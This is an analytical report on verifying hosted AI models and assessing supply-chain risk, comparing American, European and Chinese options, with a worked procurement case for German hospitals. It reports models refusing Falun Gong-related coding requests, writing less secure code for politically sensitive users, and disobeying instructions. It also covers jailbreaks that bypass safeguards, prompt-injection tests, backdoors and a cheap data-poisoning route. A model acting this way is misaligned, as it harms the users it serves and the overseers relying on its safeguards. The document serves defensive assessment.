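*Model Equality Testing* (2024), by Irena Gao, Percy Liang and Carlos Guestrin, describes a way to check whether a provider is running a model as published. Language models normally choose their words partly at random, so two different answers to one prompt don't show that the models differ. The researchers therefore collected many answers to the same prompts from each provider and from their own copy of the published weights, and used a statistical test to check whether both sets could have come from the same model. In the summer of 2024 they tested 31 services offering Meta's Llama models, and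 11 gave answers that did not match those from Meta's weights. The test does not show why they differed. A provider may have compressed the weights to run them more cheaply, changed a setting or introduced a bug.

Will Cai and colleagues found in *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) that such tests have trouble detecting subtle changes. A lightly compressed model is hard to tell from the original, and a provider can make a swap harder to detect by using the substitute model for only some requests. Comparing token probabilities works better than comparing text, but many providers don't return those probabilities.

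These tests need a reference copy, which exists only for open-weight models. A customer of a closed model can only compare the model's current answers with its earlier ones. Even developers can miss a change this way. In August 2025 a routing error at Anthropic began sending some requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer prompts. The error affected 16% of that model's requests in the worst hour, and Anthropic later said that its own evaluations had not captured the decline users were reporting.

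None of these comparisons would reveal a swap to a backdoored copy of the same model unless the test prompts happened to contain the trigger.

### What signatures and attestation could prove

Cryptographic checks can give stronger evidence of which model is running than any comparison of answers. A developer can sign a model's weights by computing a fingerprint of the file and signing the fingerprint with a secret key. Anyone who downloads the file can then confirm that nobody has changed it. API customers never receive the file, so they also need attestation from the provider's hardware that it is running the signed weights.

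| Check | What it can prove | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Developer's signature on a downloaded model | The signed files are the ones the developer published | Whether the developer's own model has a backdoor, and whether someone altered files outside the signature, such as the chat template |
| Attestation of the provider's code alone | Which program handled the prompt | Which weights the program loaded |
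| Attestation of code that also checks the weights' fingerprint | Which program and which weights handled the prompt | Backdoors already in either, and reports forged by someone with access to the hardware |

The third arrangement would solve the problem of a model that changes overnight, because the insurer's software could block every prompt unless the fingerprint matched the version the insurer had tested. The arrangement would also expose a signature check hidden in the serving code, if someone had read that code.

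A provider could offer this without publishing its weights. An independent auditor could scan the weights on the provider's premises and sign a statement containing the weights' fingerprint. Attestation would then show the insurer that the API was running the scanned weights. The insurer would still depend on the quality of the scan, and current scanners miss some of the backdoors that researchers plant to test them.

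## Country of origin and place of hosting as separate risks

Some risks of using a Chinese AI model come from whoever trained it, and others from whoever runs it. Alibaba, DeepSeek and Z.ai publish the weights of their models, so a company in Lyon or San Francisco can run them on servers that no Chinese company controls. This carries different risks from using DeepSeek's own chatbot, although people often treat the two as equivalent.

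Suppose the insurer in Lyon trusts the French state and distrusts the Chinese one. In the table, "hosted in China" means a company under Chinese jurisdiction runs the model, because ownership can matter as much as the server's location.

| | Hosted in France | Hosted in China |
|---|---|---|
| Made in France, such as an open-weight model from Mistral | China has no power over the developer or the host | China can obtain prompts or stop the service |
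| Made in China, such as Alibaba's Qwen | China has no power over the host, but the weights may carry a backdoor, a political bias or weak safeguards | Both sets of risks |

The risks of data disclosure, logging and service cut-off depend on where a model is hosted, so an insurer can avoid Chinese orders by running Qwen, a Chinese model, in France. The risks of backdoors, bias and weak safeguards remain, because they come from the model's weights, which are the same wherever the model runs.

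The two sets of risks partly overlap. A backdoored agent could send documents out of a French data centre, and a dishonest host could alter a good model. A host can also add filters to a model with weak safeguards. The developer of a closed model decides who may host it, so a customer has much less freedom to choose the model and the host separately.

Origin can be hard to establish too. Cursor built its Composer 2 model on a Chinese one, and DeepSeek made one of its smaller R1 models by training Meta's Llama on answers from the full-size R1.

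### Airbnb, DoorDash and Cursor

On 20 November 2026, two Republican committee chairmen in the US House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, published a report opposing American companies' use of Chinese models. Their committees, the House Homeland Security Committee and House Select Committee on China (2026), had investigated for seven months. They found that Chinese open-weight models were already widely used because they are cheap, easy to customise and nearly as good as the leading American models.

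Airbnb runs customised versions of Qwen on American servers. One helps to handle about 80,000 daily exchanges with guests and hosts, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The delivery company DoorDash had deployed 25 families of Chinese models. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American businesses use these models. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) notes that the House committees called these two companies and Anysphere, which makes Cursor, "illustrative, not exhaustive".

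The chairmen want the United States to develop competitive open-weight models of its own and to find out where Chinese ones are running. They also recommend sharing information about threats, working with allies on lasting rules, and penalising developers that illicitly copy American models' abilities. Smalley (2026) reported in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* that they would bar Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

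Chinese state media had already attacked the inquiry in August, when the Global Times article *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026) quoted industry experts who called it politically driven and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The experts may be right on both points, but political motives do not make the argument for the inquiry unsound.

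### The argument for exclusion

The argument for excluding Chinese models even from American or European servers has four premises:

- The Chinese state can compel the developer to help it.
- The developer could plant a backdoor in the weights.
- Tests cannot rule a backdoor out.
- Removing the model later would be slow and expensive.

China's intelligence law supports the claim that the state can compel a developer. But if the insurer has already downloaded a model, no order to the developer can change that copy. The state would have to act before the developer publishes the model, or wait for the insurer to install a new version. If the insurer uses the model through an API instead, the developer could change it at any time without telling the insurer.

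Researchers have shown that planting a backdoor in a model is possible, though there is no confirmed public case of an attacker using one against people who relied on the model. A developer that hid one in published weights would leave permanent evidence with thousands of people, some of whom work for rival companies or foreign intelligence agencies. If one of them found it, the developer could lose most of its foreign customers. That risk makes a crude backdoor unlikely, but it is less of a deterrent to a state that wants a single well-hidden backdoor to use in a crisis.

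The premise about testing is true, but it applies to every model. Open-weight models have an advantage here because customers can scan the weights, while customers of a closed model can usually test only its answers.

The chairmen cite Huawei and ZTE to show how slow removal can be. A House committee warned about the two companies' telecoms equipment in 2012, but American carriers kept buying it, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The chairmen think AI could be worse, because a company can adapt and rename a model and build it into other products without disclosing where the model came from. DoorDash estimated that replacing one of its Chinese models could take six months.

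However, that estimate was for a model embedded in a larger system. A company that calls a model through a standard interface, and has already tested a second one, can switch much faster. Replacing a model also doesn't require physical work on phone masts. The Huawei comparison works best for models that a company has heavily customised or that came hidden inside a supplier's product. Those cases are a good reason for the chairmen's proposal to find out which models are running.

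Even if all four premises are true, they don't establish that a company should exclude Chinese models, because they don't show how large the remaining risk is or whether the alternative is safer. An American arms manufacturer can easily justify excluding Chinese models, since it is an obvious target and can afford others. The insurer would find this harder to justify if its model only summarises letters and cannot contact outside servers, because a backdoor could do little beyond producing a bad summary.

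Running the model locally also removes much of the danger that people associate with Chinese AI. As IANS reported, the committees accept that users' data are much less likely to go directly to China if the model runs on American servers. They also admit that American developers don't yet offer an open-weight model with the same mix of price, performance and flexibility. If the insurer replaced Qwen on a French server with an American company's API, it would swap a risk in the weights for exposure to American orders to disclose data or cut off service. A good enough French open-weight model would avoid both risks.

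### What American government tests have found

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) tests AI models for the US Commerce Department. It is part of the department's standards agency, NIST, which now calls it CAISSI. The table shows five of its evaluations of Chinese models.

| Model | Date | Main finding |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Behind American models in performance, cost and security |
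| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | About eight months behind the leading models |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | About as capable as OpenAI's GPT-5.2, released six months earlier |
| Kimi K3, tested with the UK's AI Security Institute | July 2026 | Better than GLM-5.2 at hacking tasks, which its safeguards did not block |
| Z.ai's GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | The most capable open-weight model at hacking |

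The 2025 evaluation compared the DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. VentureBeat reported that the evaluation found DeepSeek 12 times more susceptible to agent hijacking, which here means prompt injection against an agent. The evaluation's conclusion about cost looks weaker now, because the House committees found a year later that low cost was one of the main reasons companies chose Chinese models.

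CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026) suggests that the 2025 security finding is also out of date. CAISI placed malicious instructions in simulated emails, calendar entries and documents, using the most effective of 31 public attacks in each case. None of them hijacked GLM-5.2. When CAISI used software to develop new attacks for each model, GLM-5.2 resisted them longer than other open-weight models but not as long as closed American ones. A buyer who rejected every Chinese model because of the 2025 figure would therefore be relying on a weakness that is largely absent from at least one newer model.

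GLM-5.2's safeguards against misuse were uneven. It refused most of 30 openly malicious hacking requests, even when CAISI added a jailbreak, but it refused none of ten tasks that involved developing working exploits without an openly malicious purpose. It also answered sensitive biology questions more often than the American models did.

CAISI downloaded the weights and ran them on its own cloud servers, and warned that Z.ai's API might give different results. The assessment therefore measures how the model would behave on an American or European host, and does not cover the risks of sending data to Z.ai. It also did not include a search for backdoors.

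Competitors have also tested these models. In *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (2026), Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues at Anthropic used simple techniques to bypass GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time. The same attacks failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Z.ai, which shared some of the concern about hacking, delayed publishing the weights by two weeks to strengthen its safety controls, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

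Weak safeguards mostly endanger people other than the customer. The House committees cite breaches at several large South Korean banks in late September and early October 2026, in which the attacker reportedly used a tool powered by a DeepSeek model. Refusing to run DeepSeek themselves would not have made the banks safer. Anyone who has a model's open weights, whether the model is Chinese or American, can also remove its safeguards. Banning Chinese models in ordinary businesses would do little to prevent such misuse, because criminals could still download them.

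The insurer has more reason to worry about a model that disobeys its instructions. The security company Irregular found that GLM-5.3 repeatedly did so in tests, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026). This risk also comes with the weights, but the insurer can test for it before giving the model access to anything important.

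### Tibet, Falun Gong and insecure code

The best-known evidence that political bias in a Chinese model can affect ordinary work comes from CrowdStrike's *Security Flaws in DeepSeek-Generated Code Linked to Political Triggers* (2025). The security company ran the full DeepSeek-R1 model from its published weights, so filters in DeepSeek's app or API could not affect the results.

The researchers combined each of 50 coding tasks with 121 versions of the model's standing instructions. The details in these instructions, such as writing code "for a cybersecurity company based in Taiwan", had no bearing on the tasks. The researchers sent each combination five times, for a total of 30,250 prompts per model. A language model then graded the security of the code. When its grades were compared with a human's for 85 answers, it was 91% accurate at spotting vulnerable code.

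In CrowdStrike's tests, DeepSeek's R1 wrote vulnerable code 19% of the time when given no added details. When told that the code was for an industrial control system based in Tibet, it did so 27.2% of the time. This is an increase of about 8 percentage points, or almost 50% in relative terms by CrowdStrike's account. R1 also refused 45% of requests for code for Falun Gong, a spiritual movement banned in China, while Western models almost always wrote the code.

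Uren (2025), in *DeepSeek and Musk's Grok Both Toe the Party Line*, suspects CrowdStrike of cherry-picking because it gave an exact rate for only this setting. The numbers give some support to that suspicion. Each setting produced 250 answers, so 27.2% is 68 vulnerable programs, compared with about 48 without the added details. Even if the details had no effect, roughly two of the 120 other settings would show an increase that large by chance.

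However, CrowdStrike found statistically significant increases for several settings, including mentions of Falun Gong, Uyghurs and Tibet. Subjects with so much in common are unlikely to have stood out by chance. In a follow-up, the researchers repeatedly asked R1 to build a website for a Uyghur community group, and every version had severe security flaws. In one, anybody could open the administrator's page. A football fan club's website had much milder flaws. The effect is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

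### Planted or accidental?

CrowdStrike considers it unlikely that DeepSeek trained R1 to write insecure code. It suggests the insecure code may be a side effect called emergent misalignment, in which training a model on one narrow behaviour makes it behave badly elsewhere. Chinese rules require AI services to "adhere to core socialist values". Training for that may have taught R1 to associate certain groups with something bad, and this association may then have affected its code. After the study, Republican congressman Darin LaHood said it showed that the Chinese Communist Party "will use any tool at its disposal to undermine our national security", which CrowdStrike did not conclude.

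The evidence favours CrowdStrike's explanation. R1 wrote vulnerable code only slightly more often with the Tibetan trigger than without it, and a useful backdoor would be far more reliable. A saboteur would also want a program that runs well and has one hidden vulnerability. In one example, R1 wrote a payment program that was not valid code, so the customer would have noticed that it did not work.

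The refusals look more deliberate. R1 often produced a plan for a full answer to a request about Falun Gong, then refused at the last moment. CrowdStrike had no outside filter running, so this behaviour must be in the weights. DeepSeek probably trained the model to avoid such subjects, but Chinese rules openly require this censorship, so it doesn't fit the definition of a backdoor well, because a backdoor has to be concealed.

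Whether the bias is accidental or deliberate hardly matters to a Uyghur organisation, which gets worse code in either case and should use another model. It matters more to everyone else, because a tester can guess from Chinese politics which subjects would trigger an accidental bias, but a saboteur could choose any trigger, including the insurer's name.

Open weights also allowed CrowdStrike to remove DeepSeek's filters from the experiment and read the reasoning behind the refusals. Outside researchers usually can't do either with a closed American model.

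### The same argument from Lyon

When the Commerce Department announced its first DeepSeek evaluation, Howard Lutnick said in a statement published by NIST that the evaluation showed why "relying on foreign AI is dangerous and shortsighted". The same warning would apply to the insurer in Lyon if it relied on American AI, which is also foreign in France.

Every premise of the argument for exclusion also applies to American developers. The US government can compel them, and in June 2026 Lutnick himself ordered Anthropic to cut off foreign users. An American developer could plant a backdoor, and a French customer could not rule it out, especially without access to the weights. Many European companies also rely so heavily on American services that leaving would take years. As an American example of bias, Uren cites Elon Musk's chatbot Grok, which generated claims that Musk was fitter than the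 basketball player LeBron James.

American officials can reply that the two governments are different. The United States is France's ally, and American companies can challenge their government in open court. These are good reasons to trust American developers more, although no judge approved the June order before it took effect. But they rest on a judgement about governments, which French officials may make differently from American ones. Someone who wants to exclude Qwen from a French server but keep a closed American model has to defend that judgement, because the argument about backdoors applies to both models.

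## Assessing a cloud-hosted AI system before deployment

An organisation can answer many questions about a hosted model before sending it any real data. It should start with the legal ones, because a legal bar can rule out an option that would take months to test.

Suppose a group of six German hospitals wants a language model to condense each patient's notes into one page for the doctor starting the next shift. It is considering four options:

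- The American API is a US developer's own service, with a commitment to store data in the EU.
- The European cloud offers the same model, which a European company runs on its own servers under licence.
- The group could download a Chinese open-weight model and run it on its own servers.
- The Chinese API is the service that the Chinese model's developer runs itself.

### Official guidance

The most useful official text for a buyer is *AI Data Security* (2025), which the US National Security Agency wrote with two other US agencies and the cybersecurity agencies of Australia, New Zealand and Britain. It explains how to classify, sign, encrypt and monitor data, and what assurances to seek from a model's developer.

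In January 2026 the European standards body ETSI (2026) released EN 304 223, which sets minimum security requirements for AI models and systems. Its 13 principles cover five phases, from design to end of life, according to Cyber Compliance Watch's *ETSI EN 304 223*. ETSI wrote the standard for everyone in the supply chain, so the hospital group can ask each supplier which requirements it meets. ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, published a framework in 2023 that starts with ordinary IT security, then adds measures specific to AI and rules for particular sectors.

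The US standards agency NIST is working on more detailed guidance. *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems* (2025) will adapt its general catalogue of security measures to language models and AI agents, among other uses. NIST changed "AI" to "Super Intelligence" in the title in October 2026 because of an executive order. Its *Cybersecurity Framework Profile for Artificial Intelligence*, a preliminary draft from December 2025, helps organisations fit AI into an existing security programme.

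These documents deal mainly with attackers. NIST's draft profile covers only cybersecurity, and the NSA and its partners do not discuss government orders to providers, although the NSA collects data under Section 702. A buyer therefore has to add the legal steps to the assessment.

### Nine steps and their evidence

| Step | Evidence to ask for | How strong it is |
|---|---|---|
| 1. List the data | A record of everything the software sends during a trial with invented patients | Proof, for that trial |
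| 2. Trace every company | Contracts, subcontractor lists and ownership records | A promise, partly checkable in public registers |
| 3. Map the laws | A written legal opinion on each company | A judgement that a court could reject |
| 4. Check who can read what | Data-flow diagram, retention terms, audit report, attestation | Mostly a promise; an audit checks samples, and attestation can prove which code runs if the hardware is sound |
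| 5. Verify the model | Signature, file fingerprints, component list | Proof of who published the files; a promise about how the developer made them |
| 6. Test the model on the task | Error counts on the group's own notes | Statistical evidence, for similar notes |
| 7. Limit what it can reach | Records of failed attempts to get past the limits | Proof, for the routes tried |
| 8. Plan for loss of service | A timed drill with the service switched off | Proof that the backup worked that day |
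| 9. Set conditions for reassessment | A list of events, with a named person responsible | The group's own promise |

### The data and the companies

The group will probably write only "patient notes" on its first list. A trial with invented patients would show what else the software sends, such as earlier discharge letters, a relative's phone number or the logged-in doctor's name. The group can then remove whatever the summary doesn't need, such as insurance numbers.

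The NSA and its partners advise giving an AI system's output the same classification as its input. A summary of a psychiatric file, however short, should therefore be classified the same way as the file. So should logs and the document index.

Tracing the companies usually takes longer. The group might buy the summary tool from a software firm in Munich, which reaches the model through a gateway, which uses an American cloud company. For each firm, the group needs to know who owns it, where its support staff work, and whether it holds readable text, encryption keys or the model's weights. It should also confirm that the European cloud operator holds the weights and doesn't just resell the American API.

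### German rules for health data

Section 393 of Book V of the German Social Code sets conditions for processing health data in a cloud service. BVMed, the German medical technology association, lists four duties:

- The service needs a C5 Type 2 attestation. C5 is a catalogue of cloud security criteria from Germany's federal cybersecurity agency, and a Type 2 report means that an auditor tested whether the measures worked over a period of time.
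- The data must stay in permitted regions. These are Germany, the rest of the European Economic Area, and countries with an EU adequacy decision, according to Inside Privacy.
- The body that processes the data must have an establishment in Germany.
- The hospital and its suppliers must take appropriate security measures.

A Type 1 report, which covers only the design of the measures, has not been enough since July 2025, as the German hospital federation DKG (2025) notes. The group should also check that the report covers the model service and not just the provider's storage.

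The Chinese API fails because China has no adequacy decision. In heise online's *Consultants*, a critic, Sachs, argues that section 393 conflicts with the GDPR and therefore does not apply, so a company could sign a contract with a Chinese partner. But the group should drop this option, because such a case would probably end up at the EU's Court of Justice and the group would still have to satisfy the GDPR's own transfer rules.

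The American API is harder to judge. Storing data in the EU satisfies the rule on regions only if the model also runs in a permitted place. Lawyers disagree about remote access. According to BDPK (2026), an association of private hospitals, some argue that even theoretical access from a country without an adequacy decision breaks the rule. BDPK considers this stricter than the GDPR allows and wants parliament to change the section.

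An American developer that participates in the EU-US Data Privacy Framework is covered by an adequacy decision. If the EU's Court of Justice annulled the Framework, an ordinary company could switch to standard contractual clauses, but the group could not, because Section 393 does not accept those clauses for processing outside Europe. On the strict reading, even the possibility of access from the United States would then be unlawful, and the group might have to stop using the American API at short notice.

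The European cloud fits the section best, provided it has the attestation and a German establishment. The section covers cloud services, which German law defines as remote access to a scalable pool of shared computing resources, so the group's own servers probably fall outside it. But if one subsidiary runs such a pool for all six hospitals, a regulator might call that a cloud service too. The group should get a written opinion before it buys the hardware.

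For each remaining company, the group also needs to list the governments that could order it to disclose data or cut off service, and carry out a transfer impact assessment if data would leave Europe under standard clauses. German criminal law also requires doctors to bind any outside firm that sees patients' secrets to confidentiality.

### Who can read the notes

The group assessing the system should trace a made-up note through it and find out, at each stage, who can open the note, for how long, and who holds the encryption key. The trace should include the safety filter, the abuse-monitoring log, the backups and the support desk.

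A C5 auditor checks how a provider controls staff access and handles government requests for data. The audit is better evidence than the provider's word alone, but the auditor looks only at samples from a past period. With confidential computing, the group could check for itself which program handles the notes, if somebody it trusts had read that program's code.

If the group runs the system on its own servers, it can find the answers in its settings. It also has to configure those settings correctly, including which administrators can read the logs.

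### The model's source and version

For a downloaded model, the group should get the files from the developer's own account, check the developer's signature if there is one, and keep a copy. The signature has to cover the whole package. With the Open Source Security Foundation's signing format, for example, the developer signs a list of fingerprints, one for each file, so the signature can cover the chat template as well as the weights. Compressed versions made by volunteers will not match the developer's fingerprints, so if the group needs a smaller version, it should compress the original itself.

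An API customer can only ask for a dated model version, a promise not to change that version, and notice before its withdrawal.

For both kinds of model, the group should also ask for a component list, or AI bill of materials. *AI Supply Chain Integrity* (Hemingway, 2026) recommends such lists for seeing what an AI system is built from. A useful list names the base model, later training data, adapters and software packages, each with its version. A buyer of Cursor's Composer 2 would learn from it that the underlying model is Chinese, and the group could find out within minutes whether it was running a compromised package such as the malicious LiteLLM versions. But the supplier writes the list and may leave things out.

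The NSA and its partners advise buyers to strongly consider requiring formal certification that a model is "free from known compromised data". This certification offers limited assurance, because a developer that never looked for poisoned data could honestly say it knew of none. Buyers should also ask how the developer filtered its training data and what tests it ran.

If the group fine-tunes the model, it takes on part of the developer's job. The agencies give sound advice to sign datasets and record every change. They also suggest adding clean data to "outnumber" a few poisoned examples, but Souly and colleagues later found that extra clean data gave little protection.

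### Testing on patient notes

The group should first test the system on invented notes that contain the kinds of abbreviations, typing errors and contradictory medication lists found in its own. Sending real notes to an API, even for a test, is processing health data, so the group should use them only when the legal steps are complete.

If two doctors check 500 summaries for dangerous mistakes, such as a missing allergy, and find none, the group can be 95% confident that the true rate is below about 0.6%. If the six hospitals produce 40,000 summaries a month, up to about 240 of them could still contain a dangerous mistake. The medical director should decide before the test what rate is acceptable, and compare it with how often tired doctors miss the same things when they read the full notes.

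The doctors should run the same test on every model still under consideration. BDPK says that most language models good enough for medicine come from American companies, and that European developers currently offer none. That may be true for the hardest tasks, but summarising notes is fairly simple, and the test could show whether a French or Chinese open-weight model does it well enough.

The testers should also hide instructions in a referral letter to see whether the model follows them. If the group has the model's weights, it can run a backdoor scanner as well.

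### Containment

Since no test rules out a backdoor, the group should assume that the model may misbehave and restrict what it can do. A summary tool can be limited to reading one patient's file at a time, and only if the doctor asking for the summary may already open that file. It doesn't need internet access or permission to change the record.

If the doctor's screen automatically loads images or links from the summary, a backdoored model could put patient details into a web address, and the doctor's computer would send them out. The software should therefore display summaries as plain text.

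The group can test many of these limits by having a technician log in to the model's server and try to reach an outside address, open a second patient's file and write to the record. Each attempt should fail and trigger an alert. With an API, the group can restrict only its own software, because it doesn't control what the provider's servers do with the notes.

### Loss of service and reassessment

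If the summary tool stops, doctors can go back to reading the full notes. That takes longer but shouldn't endanger patients, as long as the notes stay easy to open and the night shift has enough staff to work without the tool. The group should switch the tool off for one shift and see what happens.

A second model shortens an outage if a different company runs it and the doctors have already tested it. The backup for the American API should not depend on another American company, since sanctions or a ruling against the Framework could affect both. The contract should require the provider to return the group's data in a usable format when the group leaves, and to delete it by a set deadline. The NSA and its partners recommend secure methods for erasing drives, including destroying the encryption key, which the group can do itself if it holds the only copy.

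An approval should lapse after a fixed period, perhaps a year, and sooner if certain things happen:

- The provider changes the model, its retention terms, a subcontractor or its owner.
- A court or legislature changes the rules, for example by annulling the Data Privacy Framework.
- The hospitals add a new kind of data or let the model do something new.
- The error rate on a fixed set of test notes rises above the agreed limit.

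The NSA and its partners suggest distinguishing gradual changes in performance from abrupt ones. Gradual changes usually mean that the incoming data have drifted away from the training data, while abrupt changes more often point to an attack. This is only a rough guide. A laboratory that switches its units of measurement overnight would cause an abrupt change without any attack, and a backdoor triggered twice a year would not noticeably affect average performance.

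In June 2026, NIST (2026) announced a mathematical proof based on the logic of Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems. It says the proof supports continuous monitoring and updating of AI systems. But updates also bring risks, so the group should rerun its tests before accepting each new model.

### Article 15 of the AI Act

The EU's AI Act will make some of this work compulsory for high-risk systems. The European Commission's *Article 15* requires such systems to be accurate, robust and secure to an appropriate level throughout their lifecycle, and their instructions to state how accurate they are. Security measures must include, "where appropriate", ways to prevent, detect and respond to data poisoning (manipulated training data) and model poisoning (manipulated pre-trained components).

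These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment, Regulation 2026/1744, postponed them. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, stand-alone high-risk systems in fields such as employment and education must comply from 2 December 2027, and systems built into products regulated by EU safety law must comply from 2 August 2028. The National Law Review lists medical devices among these products.

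A tool that only shortens notes for convenience may not be a medical device. If its maker intends it to guide treatment, it may well be one, and the AI Act treats it as high-risk if device law also requires an outside body to assess it. A hospital group that builds such a tool from downloaded weights could itself have the legal duties of a provider.

Article 15 would not settle the question of backdoors. It sets no test for poisoning, and the phrase "where appropriate" leaves open how much a company must do. It also requires resilience against "unauthorised third parties", which may not cover a developer that plants a backdoor in its own model. Until 2027 or 2028, the group can still write the article's requirements into its contracts.

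### The four options compared

| | American API | European cloud | Chinese model on own servers | Chinese API |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Where do the data sit? | Stored in the EU; the model and support staff may be elsewhere | In the EU, if the contract covers staff and backups | In the hospitals | In China |
| Who can read them? | The developer and some subcontractors | The operator; the developer only if the operator shares data | The group's own staff | The developer and its subcontractors |
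| Whom can a government order to disclose them? | The developer, under US and European law | The operator, under European law, and US law if it has enough business there | The group, under German law | The developer, under Chinese law |
| Who can stop the service? | The developer or the US government | The operator; the developer or the US government could end updates and perhaps the licence | Nobody remotely, but the group's hardware can fail | The developer or the Chinese government |
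| Does the model behave as claimed? | The group can test answers only, and the developer can change the model | The group can test answers; an auditor might scan the weights if the developer agrees | The group can scan a fixed copy, but the scan may miss a backdoor | The group can test answers only, and the developer can change the model |

For the summary tool, running the model on the group's own servers is the best option on the first four questions. The main objection is the model's origin, but with these limits in place the main danger is a bad summary, which doctors must guard against with any model. If a European open-weight model does as well in the test, the group should choose it to avoid that objection.

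This choice assumes that the group can run the servers properly. BDPK argues that large clouds protect health data better than hospitals' own systems because they have backup sites and staff who watch for attacks day and night. Its members want to use those clouds, but a hospital whose IT department already struggles to install updates should take the argument seriously and choose the European cloud. The American API would be the third choice, mainly because a court ruling or a US government order could end its use.

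### If the task is public web text

If the group instead wants summaries of published treatment guidelines, Section 393 no longer matters, because there are no health data, and disclosure would harm nobody. Even the Chinese API becomes a reasonable candidate, so the group can choose mostly on quality and price.

That holds only while the prompts contain no patient information. A doctor may well type "guidelines for a 34-year-old teacher with Huntington's disease", which could identify someone in a small town. The group would need a filter or a form that accepts only web addresses, because an instruction to staff would not be enough.

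Another risk of public text is that strangers can edit it, which they mostly can't do with private notes. They can insert prompt injections or, if the group trains a model on the text, poison the training data. Some public datasets are only lists of web addresses, so anyone who buys an expired address can replace the content there. The NSA and its partners report that an attacker can buy enough addresses to poison one such dataset for as little as $60. They advise comparing each downloaded file with a fingerprint recorded by the dataset's curator and discarding any file that doesn't match.

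### If the model can act

If the model can order blood tests, change prescriptions and send letters, the fifth question becomes the most important, and running the model on the group's own servers no longer makes a backdoor nearly harmless. Prompt injection through a referral letter could do as much damage as a backdoor, whichever country the model came from.

The group should give the model a separate account with a short list of permitted actions, and have ordinary software check each action. For example, the software could reject any dose outside the normal range, however confident the model's explanation. A doctor should approve every prescription, but approval protects patients less than it seems to, because a doctor who has clicked "confirm" on two hundred correct orders may not read the next one. The group could insert deliberate errors during training exercises to measure how many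 the doctors catch.

Losing access to the model could also delay treatment if nurses come to rely on it to order tests, so the group needs a manual procedure that staff practise. Official guidance on AI agents is at an earlier stage. On 9 November, NIST (2026) published a draft classification of attacks on agents and ways to limit them, with comments open until 18 December.

None of the four options is ready to change prescriptions without a doctor's approval. The group should start with actions that are easy to reverse, such as drafting letters for a doctor to send. Using a model of Chinese origin for anything more would be hard to defend to patients, but a closed American model would need the same limits because the group could not inspect it at all.

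### Who accepts the remaining risk

The hospitals' management has to decide whether to accept the remaining risks, because neither the IT department nor the supplier can accept them on patients' behalf. If the summary tool ran on the group's own servers, management would be accepting that some summaries will be wrong, that the weights may contain a backdoor nobody has found, and that an intruder may get into the servers. With the European cloud, it would also be accepting that the operator might disclose notes under a secret order. The American API would add the risk of a sudden cut-off.

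Each entry in the risk record should give the name of the person who accepted the risk, their reason, and the date the decision expires. Certification does not remove any of these risks, so "the provider is certified" is not a reason to accept one.

The law limits which risks management can accept. The GDPR requires an impact assessment before an organisation processes health data on a large scale. If the assessment finds a high risk that the organisation cannot reduce, it must consult the data protection authority before starting, and the authority can forbid the project.
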